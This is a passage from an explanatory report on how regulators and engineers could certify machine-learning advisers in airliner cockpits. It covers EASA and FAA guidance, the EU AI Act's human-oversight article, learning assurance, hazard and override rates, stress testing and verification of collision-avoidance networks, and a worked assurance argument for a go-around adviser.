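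The law also restricted the approval of new airliners that lack a modern alerting system, one that separates warnings, cautions and advisories and helps the crew prioritise. Congress later exempted the remaining versions of the 737 MAX on condition that Boeing made other safety improvements.

Neither the law nor the FAA's 2024 guidance on system safety replaced the four-second figure with another universal one. The guidance still depends on pilots recognising the failure, and a machine-learning adviser that has misjudged a wet runway may show no sign of failure. Its manufacturer would have to prove that pilots can use other evidence to recognise a bad recommendation in time.

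### EASA's route from guidance to rules

EASA is now turning its guidance into rules. In Issue 02 of its Concept Paper, EASA describes the objectives as usable but not "definitive or detailed guidance". The paper is not law, but manufacturers cannot ignore it, because EASA can apply the objectives to a particular aircraft through a Certification Review Item, a document that records how the regulator and applicant will handle an unusual feature.

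EASA's November 2025 proposal, NPA 2025-07, would create general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Halldale explains that the proposal sets new, technology-neutral requirements instead of adapting existing regulations. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that the proposal leaves room for "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas". In September 2026, AVweb reported that EASA's rulemaking system listed the proposal as awaiting responses to comments.

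The general specifications would not by themselves establish how a cockpit system must comply with CS-25. The second proposal is meant to do that, and Bailey reported that EASA planned to issue it in 2026. EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* page did not list it at the end of May, and AVweb still described it as a future step in September. The task is large because, according to its terms of reference, EASA intends to amend several regulations, including those on aircrew, air traffic control and aerodromes, along with all related certification specifications.

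Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper is proceeding separately, and EASA may still revise it in response to the comments. EASA calls it the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller, an EASA representative, shows the phase that includes both the paper and the rulemaking running to 2027.

The September paper for Asia-Pacific authorities is EASA's clearest recent statement of what it expects of the human role. EASA writes that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and suggests that regulators ask whether the pilot's expected role is realistic in abnormal conditions. The 737 MAX assessment would have failed that test because the crews faced a much harder task than the one Boeing had simulated.

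Certification work has started under special conditions. According to background in CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said that the agency was working on several AI projects and might certify an AI-based traffic detector early in 2026. This forecast does not establish that the detector was certified. A system that points out nearby aircraft would leave the pilot with full authority.

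### How the EU AI Act reaches the cockpit

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, affects crewed aircraft indirectly. Its list of product laws includes EASA's founding regulation only for drones. But Article 108 amends that regulation to require the European Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes detailed aviation rules for AI safety components, including airworthiness rules. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to those requirements.

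The Act's requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, records, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security. Waller's slides match several of them to EASA's ethics objectives. For example, the Act requires developers to examine their data for bias that could affect safety, and EASA has an objective on unfair bias.

Article 14, on human oversight, matters most for disagreements. The people overseeing a high-risk system must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it. They should also remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. A system that could keep climbing against the captain's commands would be difficult to reconcile with this article.

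Article 14 does not absolutely ban such a system in an airliner, because aviation rules only have to take the article into account. EASA is interpreting oversight broadly for systems that work without a pilot. As mefby describes Proposed Issue 03, EASA designed both remote oversight by a person and delegated oversight by an independent system to satisfy Article 14. If a machine may replace the human overseer, the article's protection for a captain who disagrees with the machine depends on how EASA words the final aviation rules.

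### Learning assurance

Conventional development assurance traces each line of code to a requirement. For a learned model, EASA shifts much of that work to the data and the training process, an approach it calls learning assurance. In 2021, Aviation Today quoted the agency as saying that the main challenge was to guarantee adequate performance on operational data the model had never seen.

For the go-around adviser, the process would run roughly as follows:

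1. Engineers define the operational design domain, including runway lengths, winds, aircraft weights and braking conditions, and write requirements for the model's performance there.
2. They collect and label records of approaches, check that these represent the whole domain, and keep separate sets for training and testing.
3. They choose a type of model, train it and record every setting, so that they can repeat the training.
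4. They test the trained model on approaches it has not seen, and with small changes to the inputs.
5. They convert the model to run on aircraft hardware and check that the conversion has not changed its behaviour unacceptably.
6. They test the complete system against its requirements, and confirm that the data and training evidence still support the result.

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements on the way down and verification on the way up. According to mefby, EASA adds a second V for data and learning, which makes a W. Because nobody can trace a recommendation to a written rule, the operational design domain takes over part of the role of traceability. The developer can use it to show that the recommendation arose in conditions covered by the evidence for the model.

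Testing on unseen data gives a limit on the model's likely error rate. If *n* independent test approaches represent those in service, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives, with 95 percent confidence,

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln 20 / 2*n*).

If the model is wrong on 100 of 10,000 test approaches, the measured error rate is 1 percent and the upper limit is about 2.2 percent. That limit applies to the average across the domain, so the model could be wrong on half of all approaches with standing water and still stay within it, if those approaches made up only 1 percent of the data. The developer therefore needs separate requirements for rare but dangerous conditions, and enough examples to test them.

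EASA accepts that applicants may be able to meet some objectives only partly. If a gap remains in learning assurance or explainability, Issue 02 lets the applicant reduce the risk by monitoring the model's output and falling back on a conventional system, or by letting the pilot switch the function off. These measures cannot make up for a weak safety assessment or poor information security. An off switch would let the pilot silence the adviser when it is distracting, but the pilot would then lose its warning about the wet runway.

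The applicant should set target values and thresholds in advance, then collect operational data after approval and check that the design's assumptions still hold. For an advisory system, this data could include how often captains reject its recommendations, although the rejection rate alone would not show whether the captain or the system was right.

### The bar on the highest assurance levels

Applicants cannot yet use learning assurance to get AI approved for the most critical functions. Issue 02 states that EASA will at first accept only applications where the AI part of the system contains no items at airborne assurance levels A or B. It adds that developers should not reduce the assurance levels of items within that part. EASA cites limited experience and a lack of accepted ways to meet some of the hardest objectives, and it intends to revisit the limit.

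Certification requirements depend on how severe the effects of a failure would be, regardless of the AI level. They would probably exclude a learned system that could command a go-around just above the runway, but not one that could only recommend it. They could even exclude a Level 1A display, such as one that shows the runway's position in fog.

The ban on reductions affects run-time assurance. Conventional practice lets a developer build one part to level A and another to level C if the two are independent and both would have to go wrong to cause a catastrophe. ASTM's standard relies on similar reasoning. On a plain reading, Issue 02 does not allow a lower level for the learned controller, although a monitor can cover gaps in the evidence about the model.

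It is unclear whether Proposed Issue 03 keeps Issue 02's ban on learned components at levels A and B. According to mefby's summary, the draft would allow a one-level reduction for a system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall, subject to a decision by an EASA board. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures or go below a fixed minimum. This would soften the ban on reductions and might bring a level B function down to C, but it would not open levels A and B themselves to learned components. The draft is also not final, so it is safer for a manufacturer starting a project now to assume that Issue 02's ban applies.

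### The FAA's roadmap and the joint standard

The FAA has published less detail. The first version of its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* came out in 2024, and no later one appears to be public. The roadmap sets out principles for using existing aviation processes and introducing AI in small steps. It distinguishes learned models, which stay fixed in service, from models that keep learning, because the evidence for the latter can go out of date during operation. It also warns against treating AI as a person. On that view, an AI "co-pilot" is equipment that a manufacturer is responsible for, and calling it a crewmember would not transfer any responsibility to it.

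Weitering (2024), in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, noted that the FAA's roadmap gives no dates for adopting AI, whereas EASA's anticipates pilot assistance this decade and fully autonomous airliners around 2050. Urban Air Mobility News reported that the FAA also planned to ask applicants to disclose their use of AI and discuss a certification path early in development. Early discussion is important when each project may need its own special conditions.

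*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on research that ended in September 2024, describes uncertainty about how to use and certify AI and machine learning with confidence. In *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025) say the basic difficulty is that developers infer functions from data instead of coding them from requirements.

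SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe are developing a joint industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324, that could give both regulators a common method. Their committee dates from 2019 and includes regulators, manufacturers and universities. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025.

The standard's publication date is uncertain. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming for June 2026, while EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gave a target of 31 December 2026. As of early October 2026, there appears to be no announcement of its publication. Publication alone would not make it binding. EASA and the FAA would still have to accept it as a way of complying with their rules, and could limit the systems or assurance levels it covered.

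The following table gives the position in October 2026.

| Document | Status | Legal effect on a learned cockpit system |
|---|---|---|
| Part 25 and CS-25 | In use | Binding once the regulator includes them in the requirements for a design |
| Special conditions | Written for individual designs | Binding for the design concerned |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Published March 2024 | None by itself; EASA may use it in a project |
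| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Consultation closed 12 August 2026 | None |
| NPA 2025-07 | Comments closed; responses awaited | None until EASA adopts the specifications |
| EASA's second AI proposal | Apparently unpublished | None |
| AI Act, Article 108 | Enacted in 2024 | Directs those who write aviation rules |
| FAA roadmap, Version I | Published 2024 | None |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft | None until a regulator accepts it |

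### The missing limits on wrong overrides

None of these documents specifies how often a system may wrongly override a pilot, or a pilot a system. Section 25.1309 partly answers the first question. If a wrong override by the system is hazardous, it may occur at most 10⁻⁷ times per flight hour, or 2 × 10⁻⁷ times per two-hour flight. If pilot and system disagree on one flight in 1,000 and the system always prevails, it can be wrong in only 0.02 percent of disagreements.

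In the earlier example, the system was wrong in 16 percent of disagreements inside its operational design domain, which would be 800 times the limit. The design could comply only if no more than one wrong override in 800 had a hazardous effect, for example because the system acted only where an unnecessary climb was nearly harmless. This condition is much stricter than being right more often than the pilot.

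It is also unclear whether a bad prediction counts as a failure under 25.1309. The numerical limits there suit a broken sensor or a software error better than a model that works as its developers intended but predicts wrongly. A manufacturer might class the bad prediction as ordinary performance, so the limits would not apply. Issue 02 asks applicants to address AI's specific features in the safety assessment, but a rule on overrides would need to state that wrong predictions count as failures.

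No numerical limit applies when the pilot wrongly overrides the system. Safety assessments assign no probability to pilot error, and section 25.1302 requires help with errors only as far as practicable. If a captain rejected correct advice to go around and ran off the runway, the assessment might not count that as a system failure. A failure to give advice might also be treated as minor, since the aircraft was already certifiable without the system.

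The present rules therefore put much more pressure on manufacturers to prevent harmful interventions than to provide useful ones. That suits a system whose benefits nobody has demonstrated, but it could block a system that would prevent more accidents than it caused. EASA's proposed credit for a net safety benefit would address this if the manufacturer could measure the benefit. To measure it, the manufacturer would need the two override rates from crews using the system. The regulator would also have to decide how many wrong interventions are acceptable for each accident prevented.

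## Demonstrating that the pair is safe

To show that a learned system makes flying safer, a manufacturer has to study the pilot and the system together. The safety claim therefore has to cover the cases where both are right, only the pilot is right, only the system is right, and both are wrong.

### Four outcomes

In the earlier example, the pilot was right in 95 percent of decisions, the system was right in 99 percent inside its operational design domain, and their errors were independent. The pilot and the system can each be right or wrong, which gives four outcomes that each need their own evidence.

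| Outcome | Cases in 10,000 | What the manufacturer must show | Evidence that could show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 9,405 | The system doesn't distract or delay the crew, and the two actions are compatible | Simulator flights with and without the system |
| Only the pilot right | 95 | The pilot recognises the error and can overrule the system in time | Trials with planted errors; proof that a rejection takes effect |
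| Only the system right | 495 | The pilot gives way, or the system can act safely without the pilot | Trials in which the pilot starts with a mistaken belief; records of real flights |
| Both wrong | 5 | Something else catches the error or limits the harm | Hazard analysis, stress tests, evidence for a separate monitor |

The pair can fail even when both are right, for example if they turn opposite ways around a storm.

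An overall acceptance rate can hide how pilots respond when only the system is right. Suppose the system gives good advice in 9,900 cases, and pilots already agree with it in 9,405 of them. If they accept the advice in those cases and reject it in the other 495, they have accepted 95 percent of the good advice, but the system has prevented no errors. Researchers therefore need to know what the pilot would have done without the advice.

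Cases in which the pilot and the AI are both wrong are the hardest to find because they produce no disagreement to record. Their number is also the most sensitive to shared errors, which raised it from 5 to 50 in the earlier example. A developer could estimate that number by running the system on ordinary flights without showing its output to the crew, then comparing the output with the crew's decisions. This would show how often their errors coincide, but not how pilots respond to the advice.

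### A hazard path and its reverse

Suppose a learned controller makes a hazardous error 10⁻⁵ times per flight hour. A run-time monitor misses 1 in 100 of these errors, and the pilot fails to correct 1 in 100 of those the monitor misses. The rate of uncorrected errors is

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻² × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁹ per hour,

which just meets the limit for a catastrophic failure. But this is true only if the failures are independent, or if engineers measured each probability in the right circumstances. The pilot's figure has to come from cases in which the system has made an error and the monitor has stayed silent.

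Pilots may assume all is well when the monitor is silent. If they then fail to correct the error 30 percent of the time, the rate is 3 × 10⁻⁸, 30 times the limit. The 30 percent is invented, but Skitka's students missed 41 percent of events when their aid stayed silent.

The monitor may not be independent of the controller either. Suppose a tenth of the controller's errors come from a faulty sensor that the monitor also uses, and that the monitor misses half of those. Its overall miss rate rises from 1 percent to about 6 percent, and the rate of uncorrected errors rises to about 1.8 × 10⁻⁷.

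Standard safety assessments handle such links poorly. According to Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues, in *Challenges and new Directions for the Certification of AI and Advanced Automation*, techniques such as fault trees can't deal with dependencies and changing situations well enough to analyse human performance. These weaknesses already exist without AI, they add, but machine learning and the transfer of work from people to machines may make them worse.

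In the reverse path, the pilot is right, but a monitor that can also replace the pilot's commands will sometimes do so by mistake, and the pilot will sometimes fail to cancel the intervention. The table is based on the assumptions that pilots fail to cancel 1 in 100 wrong interventions and fail to correct 30 percent of the system errors that the monitor misses, and that every uncorrected error is catastrophic.

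| | Less sensitive monitor | More sensitive monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Share of system errors missed | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Wrong interventions against the pilot, per hour | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Catastrophes from system errors, per hour | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Catastrophes from wrong interventions, per hour | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Total per hour | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | about 1 × 10⁻⁷ |

The more sensitive monitor catches nine in ten of the errors that the other misses, but more than doubles the total risk. A manufacturer that analysed only the first path would have chosen the more sensitive monitor.

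### Finding paths that nobody has drawn

Multiplying probabilities along a path helps only if somebody has identified the path. Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards, including those that don't begin with a broken part. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* explains that STPA also covers design errors, harmful interactions between components, human decisions and organisational causes.

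Analysts first map who can command what, and what feedback each party receives. They then ask how each command could be unsafe: if someone gives it in the wrong context, fails to give it, gives it too early or too late, or keeps it up for too long or too short a time. For a system that can start a go-around, the analysis might begin like this:

| How the command could be unsafe | System commands a climb | Pilot cancels the climb |
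|---|---|---|
| Given in the wrong context | There is a fire on board | The aircraft can't stop on the runway |
| Not given when needed | The runway is flooded and the captain doesn't react | The runway report is false and fuel is low |
| Too early or too late | The crew has already selected reverse thrust | Too little runway remains to land |
| Too long or too short | The climb ends below a safe height | The cancellation also disables the system on the next approach |

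Analysts next ask why each of these might happen and turn the answers into requirements. For example, the system should not be able to command a climb after the crew selects reverse thrust, and a cancellation should expire when the approach ends. In several of these cases, every component could be working as designed.

*From Silos to Systems* (2024) tested whether STPA suits AI, using cases that included an artificial pancreas and a warning system for physicians. The step that identifies unsafe commands needed little modification. But whether a command came too late often depended as much on the workflow around the system as on elapsed time. Some unsafe commands occurred without any technical failure, because different teams' processes didn't match. An airline could have the same problem if one team trained the go-around adviser on up-to-date runway reports while another supplied it with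 reports only every half hour.

STPA doesn't estimate how often these events would happen, and it can't guarantee that the list is complete. Its results are most useful for deciding what to test.

### How far testing can go

Suppose a manufacturer wants to claim that the pair mishandles fewer than 1 in 1,000 disagreements. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent disagreements would be 0.999ⁿ. That chance falls below 5 percent at about 3,000 disagreements, so the manufacturer needs that many without a failure to make the claim with 95 percent confidence. A single failure raises the number to about 4,700. If pilot and system disagree on one flight in 1,000, collecting 3,000 disagreements would take about 3 million flights.

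Researchers can stage disagreements on demand in a simulator, but trials with pilots are still far too small to show that the pair is safe. In McGuirl and Sarter's icing experiment, 30 instructor pilots flew 840 approaches in total. Even if every approach had contained a disagreement and no pilot had mishandled one, the result would support only a claim that the failure rate is below 0.36 percent. That limit also assumes that the approaches were independent, which approaches by the same pilot are not. If each pilot either always or never made a particular mistake, the experiment would amount to 30 trials, and the limit would be 9.5 percent.

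The need for surprise makes the problem worse. A pilot who has received wrong advice once in the simulator will watch for it again, so only each pilot's first disagreement with the AI resembles one on an ordinary flight. Testing 3,000 such disagreements would therefore require 3,000 pilots.

A more realistic aim is to support the smaller claim that the pilot fails less than 1 time in 100, the rate assumed in the hazard path. About 300 trials without a failure are enough to do this. Each trial would have to stage a system error for which the monitor gave no alert. Two failures among the first 30 pilots would suggest that the assumed rate was much too optimistic.

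### What simulated pilots assume

Real cases are scarce, so developers of collision-avoidance systems have simulated both the aircraft and the pilots. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers fitted a statistical model of encounters to nine months of radar tracks from across the continental United States. The model can then be used to generate as many encounters as computing time allows.

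Even this is slow when failures are rare, because directly estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes billions of simulations. Researchers can speed it up by generating dangerous encounters more often and giving each one less weight. If they generate one kind of encounter 1,000 times as often as it occurs in reality, each one counts as a thousandth of an encounter.

During the development of ACAS Xa, two major flight test campaigns included 279 scripted encounters, which engineers used to check the simulation, hear pilots' views on the alerts and find faults. Nine months of airline-style flying then showed that the traffic alerts and the tracking software needed changes. These flights could not establish a rate of one in a billion, but they gave more reason to believe the simulations.

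The simulated pilots are the weaker part. TCAS chooses its advice by assuming that every pilot responds correctly after five seconds. The model behind ACAS X varies the delay by giving a pilot who hasn't yet responded the same chance of responding each second. But the European radar studies found that real pilots often fail to follow advisories correctly.

Such assumptions can change the result considerably. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and both crews respond. If one crew ignores its advisory in 30 percent of encounters, and this is roughly like having no TCAS on that aircraft, the factor of 62 falls to about 20.

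Simulating a captain at 500 feet would be harder still. A model of how a pilot responds to a climb advisory needs only a delay and an acceleration, but a model of how a captain responds to advice to go around also needs a rule for when the captain follows the advice. The developer would have to get that rule from trials with real pilots, so simulation can't replace those trials and can only extend their results to more winds, runways and aircraft weights.

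### Searching for likely failures

Random simulation is inefficient because most of the encounters it generates end safely. Adaptive stress testing instead trains a search program to cause failures. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied this method to prototypes of ACAS X.

The search controls the random events in a simulated encounter, such as how each pilot turns or climbs before receiving an advisory. It treats ACAS X as a black box and learns from the score at the end:

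score = bonus for a failure − closest distance if there was no failure + Σ log(probability of each event).

A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The distance term steers the search towards near misses, and the last term steers it towards more plausible failures.

The program found failures from 18 of 100 starting positions with two aircraft and from 25 of 100 with three. These figures measure how often the search succeeded, so they don't mean that 18 percent of real encounters would end in a near collision. The researchers considered many of the cases extremely unlikely in practice.

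Several failures depended on the pilot's delay. The simulated pilots always complied perfectly, but they responded five seconds after a first advisory and three seconds after later ones. In one failure, an aircraft was advised to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude before its pilot reacted, and the pilot then climbed towards the other aircraft from below. Both the advice and the pilot's response followed the rules.

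With three aircraft, the search found cases in which each received conflicting messages from the other two. All three then flew at the same vertical rate and gained no separation. The development teams already knew of this problem and were working on it.

Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters that one system handled and the other didn't. ACAS X had reduced the probability of a near collision by 17 to 54 percent compared with TCAS in simulations of various sets of encounters. Yet among 27,000 simulated encounters, they found 28 in which ACAS X failed and TCAS succeeded. The reverse search found 39 in which TCAS failed and ACAS X succeeded. An update that is safer on average can therefore introduce failures that the old version didn't have.

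For the go-around adviser, the search could vary gusts, the age of the runway report and the captain's reactions to find combinations that lead to a runway overrun. It would work even if nobody could explain the model's output. However, failing to find an overrun wouldn't prove that none is possible.

### Proofs about neural networks

Software can sometimes prove that a small neural network cannot make a given error. Much of this research uses ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. *Reluplex* (2017) explains that the ACAS Xu table of advice took up more than two gigabytes, so researchers replaced it with 45 small neural networks. This saved memory but raised the question of how to certify the networks.

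The simplest proofs concern a single piece of advice. For example, if the other aircraft is far away and much slower, a network should never rank "clear of conflict" as the worst option. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) reports that 34 of the 45 networks break this rule. Most verification tools stop at one counterexample, but the paper's method estimates how common counterexamples are. For one network, the paper proves that at least 2.35 percent of the relevant inputs lead to a violation. This is not a failure rate in flight, because some inputs come up far more often than others.

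Proofs can also establish where a network is reliable. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) identified 177 regions of inputs in which an ACAS Xu network was provably safe, though in 52 of them the proof ruled out only particular kinds of wrong advice. Engineers could use such regions as contracts when verifying the rest of the aircraft, provided that something checks in flight whether the inputs are inside them.

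Good advice at each moment doesn't guarantee a safe encounter, because the advice changes as the aircraft move. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) describes a network for vertical collision avoidance that could issue an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, then reverse it to a descent at the same rate.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined whole encounters. They started from every possible near collision and worked backwards one second at a time, keeping only the positions from which the networks would have issued the commands that led there. If they reached a position where the aircraft were more than 10 nautical miles apart, they had found an encounter that began safely and ended in a near collision.

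Bak and Tran made assumptions that favoured the system. The sensors were perfect, the other aircraft flew straight at constant speed, and the system's own aircraft followed every command exactly and immediately. Even so, the networks allowed collisions. Bak and Tran could prove safety only for a version that rounded its inputs to a grid, and only with tighter limits on the aircraft's speed.

A better design may pass such a test. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) verified two simplified systems inspired by early versions of ACAS X. But all these networks are tiny by current standards. Each ACAS Xu network has five inputs and 300 internal units, whereas a go-around adviser that used a camera image would have many thousands of inputs. A proof about the adviser's whole model is therefore unlikely, but a proof about a simple monitor around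 it is realistic.

### Proofs about the team

Engineers can also prove properties of the rules that a pilot and an AI system use to settle disagreements. Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, did so for an imagined air taxi with a human pilot and a software co-pilot. The pilot has the final say in both of their scenarios. In one, tall buildings make the satellite position unreliable, and the co-pilot recommends another sensor. In the other, the pilot sees a damaged vehicle on the landing pad and aborts the landing, and the co-pilot proposes other places to land.

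The researchers wrote down what each member of the team guarantees to do, including the pilot. Software then checked whether those guarantees were enough to ensure certain properties of the team. Two of these properties concern disagreement directly:

- If the pilot disagrees that the current sensor is unreliable, the system keeps using it.
- If the system is using an unreliable sensor, then the pilot disagreed with its warning, the sensor has only just become unreliable, or no reliable sensor was available a moment earlier.

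The first property ensures that a pilot's rejection takes effect. The pair needs this when only the pilot is right, but it also applies when the pilot is wrong. The second property makes the resulting risk explicit by listing every way the aircraft can end up relying on bad data. Neither proof establishes whether the pilot or the AI is more likely to be right about the sensor.

The team then checked that the co-pilot's software met its obligations. They translated its rules into a form that a model checker could search, and ran 24 queries on the sensor scenario and 26 on the aborted landing. The whole process uncovered nine errors, five of them in the co-pilot's design. In one, the co-pilot missed the pilot's answer about whether the sensor was unreliable; in another, it missed the pilot's choice after an aborted landing. It also failed to check that a replacement sensor was reliable before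 recommending it. Ordinary testing might have found these errors too, but they arise when pilot and system disagree, which is rare in routine flights.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues assumed in their proof that the pilot always responds to a sensor warning. They didn't cover late or missing responses, or systems that learn, and left both for future work. Their co-pilot followed written rules, and its software didn't exactly match the model of the team, so some checks captured the intent of a requirement but weren't identical to it.

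The central case for the go-around adviser is a captain who does not answer. A useful proof would establish what the aircraft does when the captain says nothing, answers after the deadline or changes their mind. Engineers could prove this even if the adviser used machine learning, because the rules that handle the captain's answer can be conventional software.

### Grading a machine like a trainee

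In air traffic control, instructors have assessed AI agents by the standards they apply to human trainees, which provides a kind of evidence that cockpit research lacks. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) adapted a five-month course run by NATS, the British air traffic control provider. They tested Hawk, a rules-based agent, and Falcon, which uses optimisation to search for efficient routes. Neither used machine learning, but the method works for any kind of agent.

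Each agent controlled simulated traffic in three 30-minute exercises that its developers hadn't seen. Instructors graded safety, controlling, planning and coordination, and explained their grades in writing. A certified assessor then reviewed the reports and judged each area satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A trainee must be satisfactory in every area to pass.

| Agent and test date | Areas passed | Areas failed |
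|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025, after revision | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

Both agents kept the aircraft far enough apart, but the assessor failed them on safety because they hadn't ensured that the aircraft would stay apart. Controllers learn to give instructions that will remain safe if the wind changes or a pilot responds late. The assessor noted one unsafe instruction by Hawk and six failures to ensure separation, none of which led to a loss of separation. Both agents would have received a perfect score if the assessor had counted only losses of separation.

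The researchers tested whether instructors grade consistently by having at least seven of them assess each of 19 exercises, some controlled by trainees and some by agents. Agreement was moderate to good, with an average rank correlation of 0.59, and was about the same whether a trainee or an agent was in control.

A cockpit version could grade how a crew and a learned system handle a disagreement as well as whether the aircraft lands safely. A captain who lands from an unstable approach without checking the adviser's reason would fail even if the aircraft stopped in time. Grading both gives more information per trial, which helps when trials are few. But 90 minutes of simulated control provides almost no evidence about rare failures. The agents also worked alone, and the assessment left out communication and human factors, which a cockpit version would most need to include.

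### An assurance argument for the go-around adviser

None of these methods covers all four outcomes, so a manufacturer has to combine them. An assurance argument states a claim, divides it into parts that evidence can support, and lists the assumptions behind each part. Suppose the adviser on the approach to the wet runway can only give advice. The main claim might be:

*On approaches inside the adviser's operational design domain, a trained two-pilot crew makes fewer wrong decisions about landing or going around with the adviser than without it, and the adviser causes no new catastrophic hazard.*

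The manufacturer and the regulator would first have to agree on what counts as a wrong decision. The table shows what the rest of the argument might look like.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Main assumption | Monitoring in service | What would invalidate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The advice is accurate in every important condition | Tests on unseen approaches, with separate results for rare conditions | The test data resemble real flights | Accuracy by runway, weather and weight | A retrained model or a new source of runway reports |
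| The crew gets a warning outside the domain | Tests with unfamiliar inputs | The warning and the model don't fail together | How often the warning appears at each airport | New sensors, routes or aircraft types |
| A rejection always takes effect | Formal verification of the rules for handling answers | The software matches the verified model | Advice repeated after a rejection | Any change to those rules or to the controls |
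| Crews reject wrong advice and follow right advice | Unannounced simulator trials with both kinds | Crews in the trials behave like crews in service | Expert review of recorded disagreements | New habits, training or crew size |
| No likely combination of events makes the adviser dangerous | STPA and stress testing | The simulated aircraft and pilots are realistic | Incident reports and near misses | New procedures, or authority to act |

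A trial could test the adviser's benefit directly, though it would be expensive. If crews make the right decision on 95 percent of difficult approaches without the adviser and 98 percent with it, about 590 independent approaches in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. No trial could show that the adviser causes fewer than one catastrophe in a billion hours, so this part of the claim depends on keeping the adviser away from the controls and on the crew being able to reject its advice.

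If the manufacturer later let the adviser start the climb by itself, the argument would no longer hold, because it doesn't cover cases where the adviser overrides a captain who is right.

A model update can invalidate the crew trials as well as the accuracy tests. Suppose the old model made 100 errors in 10,000 test cases and the new one makes 80, of which 50 are new. Captains who had learned when to distrust the old model might now reject good advice in the 70 cases that the update fixed and follow bad advice in the 50 that it broke. The manufacturer should compare both versions on the same cases, as Lee and colleagues did with ACAS X and TCAS, and repeat the crew trials if the new model makes errors in different cases. The proof that a rejection takes effect would still hold, provided nobody had changed the software around the model.

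A change in pilots' habits can invalidate the safety argument even if the aircraft stays the same. Suppose crews at first accept 99.5 percent of good advice and correct 95 percent of bad advice, but after a few years of reliable service they correct only half of the bad advice.

| Wrong decisions per 10,000 | At first | After crews grow used to the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the domain | 55 | 100 |
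| Outside the domain | 185 | 1,535 |

Most flights would still go well, so the airline might not notice. Inside the domain, rejections would fall from about 145 to 100 in 10,000, but they would fall by nearly as much if the model's accuracy improved from 99 to 99.5 percent. To tell growing complacency from better advice, experts have to review recorded cases and judge who was right. They also need to include cases where the crew and the adviser agreed, since a complacent crew disagrees less often.

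Collision avoidance provides a precedent for collecting the data. When TCAS or ACAS X issues a resolution advisory, it automatically broadcasts the details, and regulators and researchers use these records to find problems. A go-around adviser could record its inputs, its advice and the crew's response.

The manufacturer should state in advance, as part of its argument, which results would require action. Suppose it claims that crews follow no more than 5 percent of wrong recommendations, and reviewers find that crews followed 3 of the first 10. If the claim were true, the chance of a result at least that bad would be only about 1 percent. The airline should then restrict the adviser or retrain its crews, even if every aircraft stopped safely on the runway.
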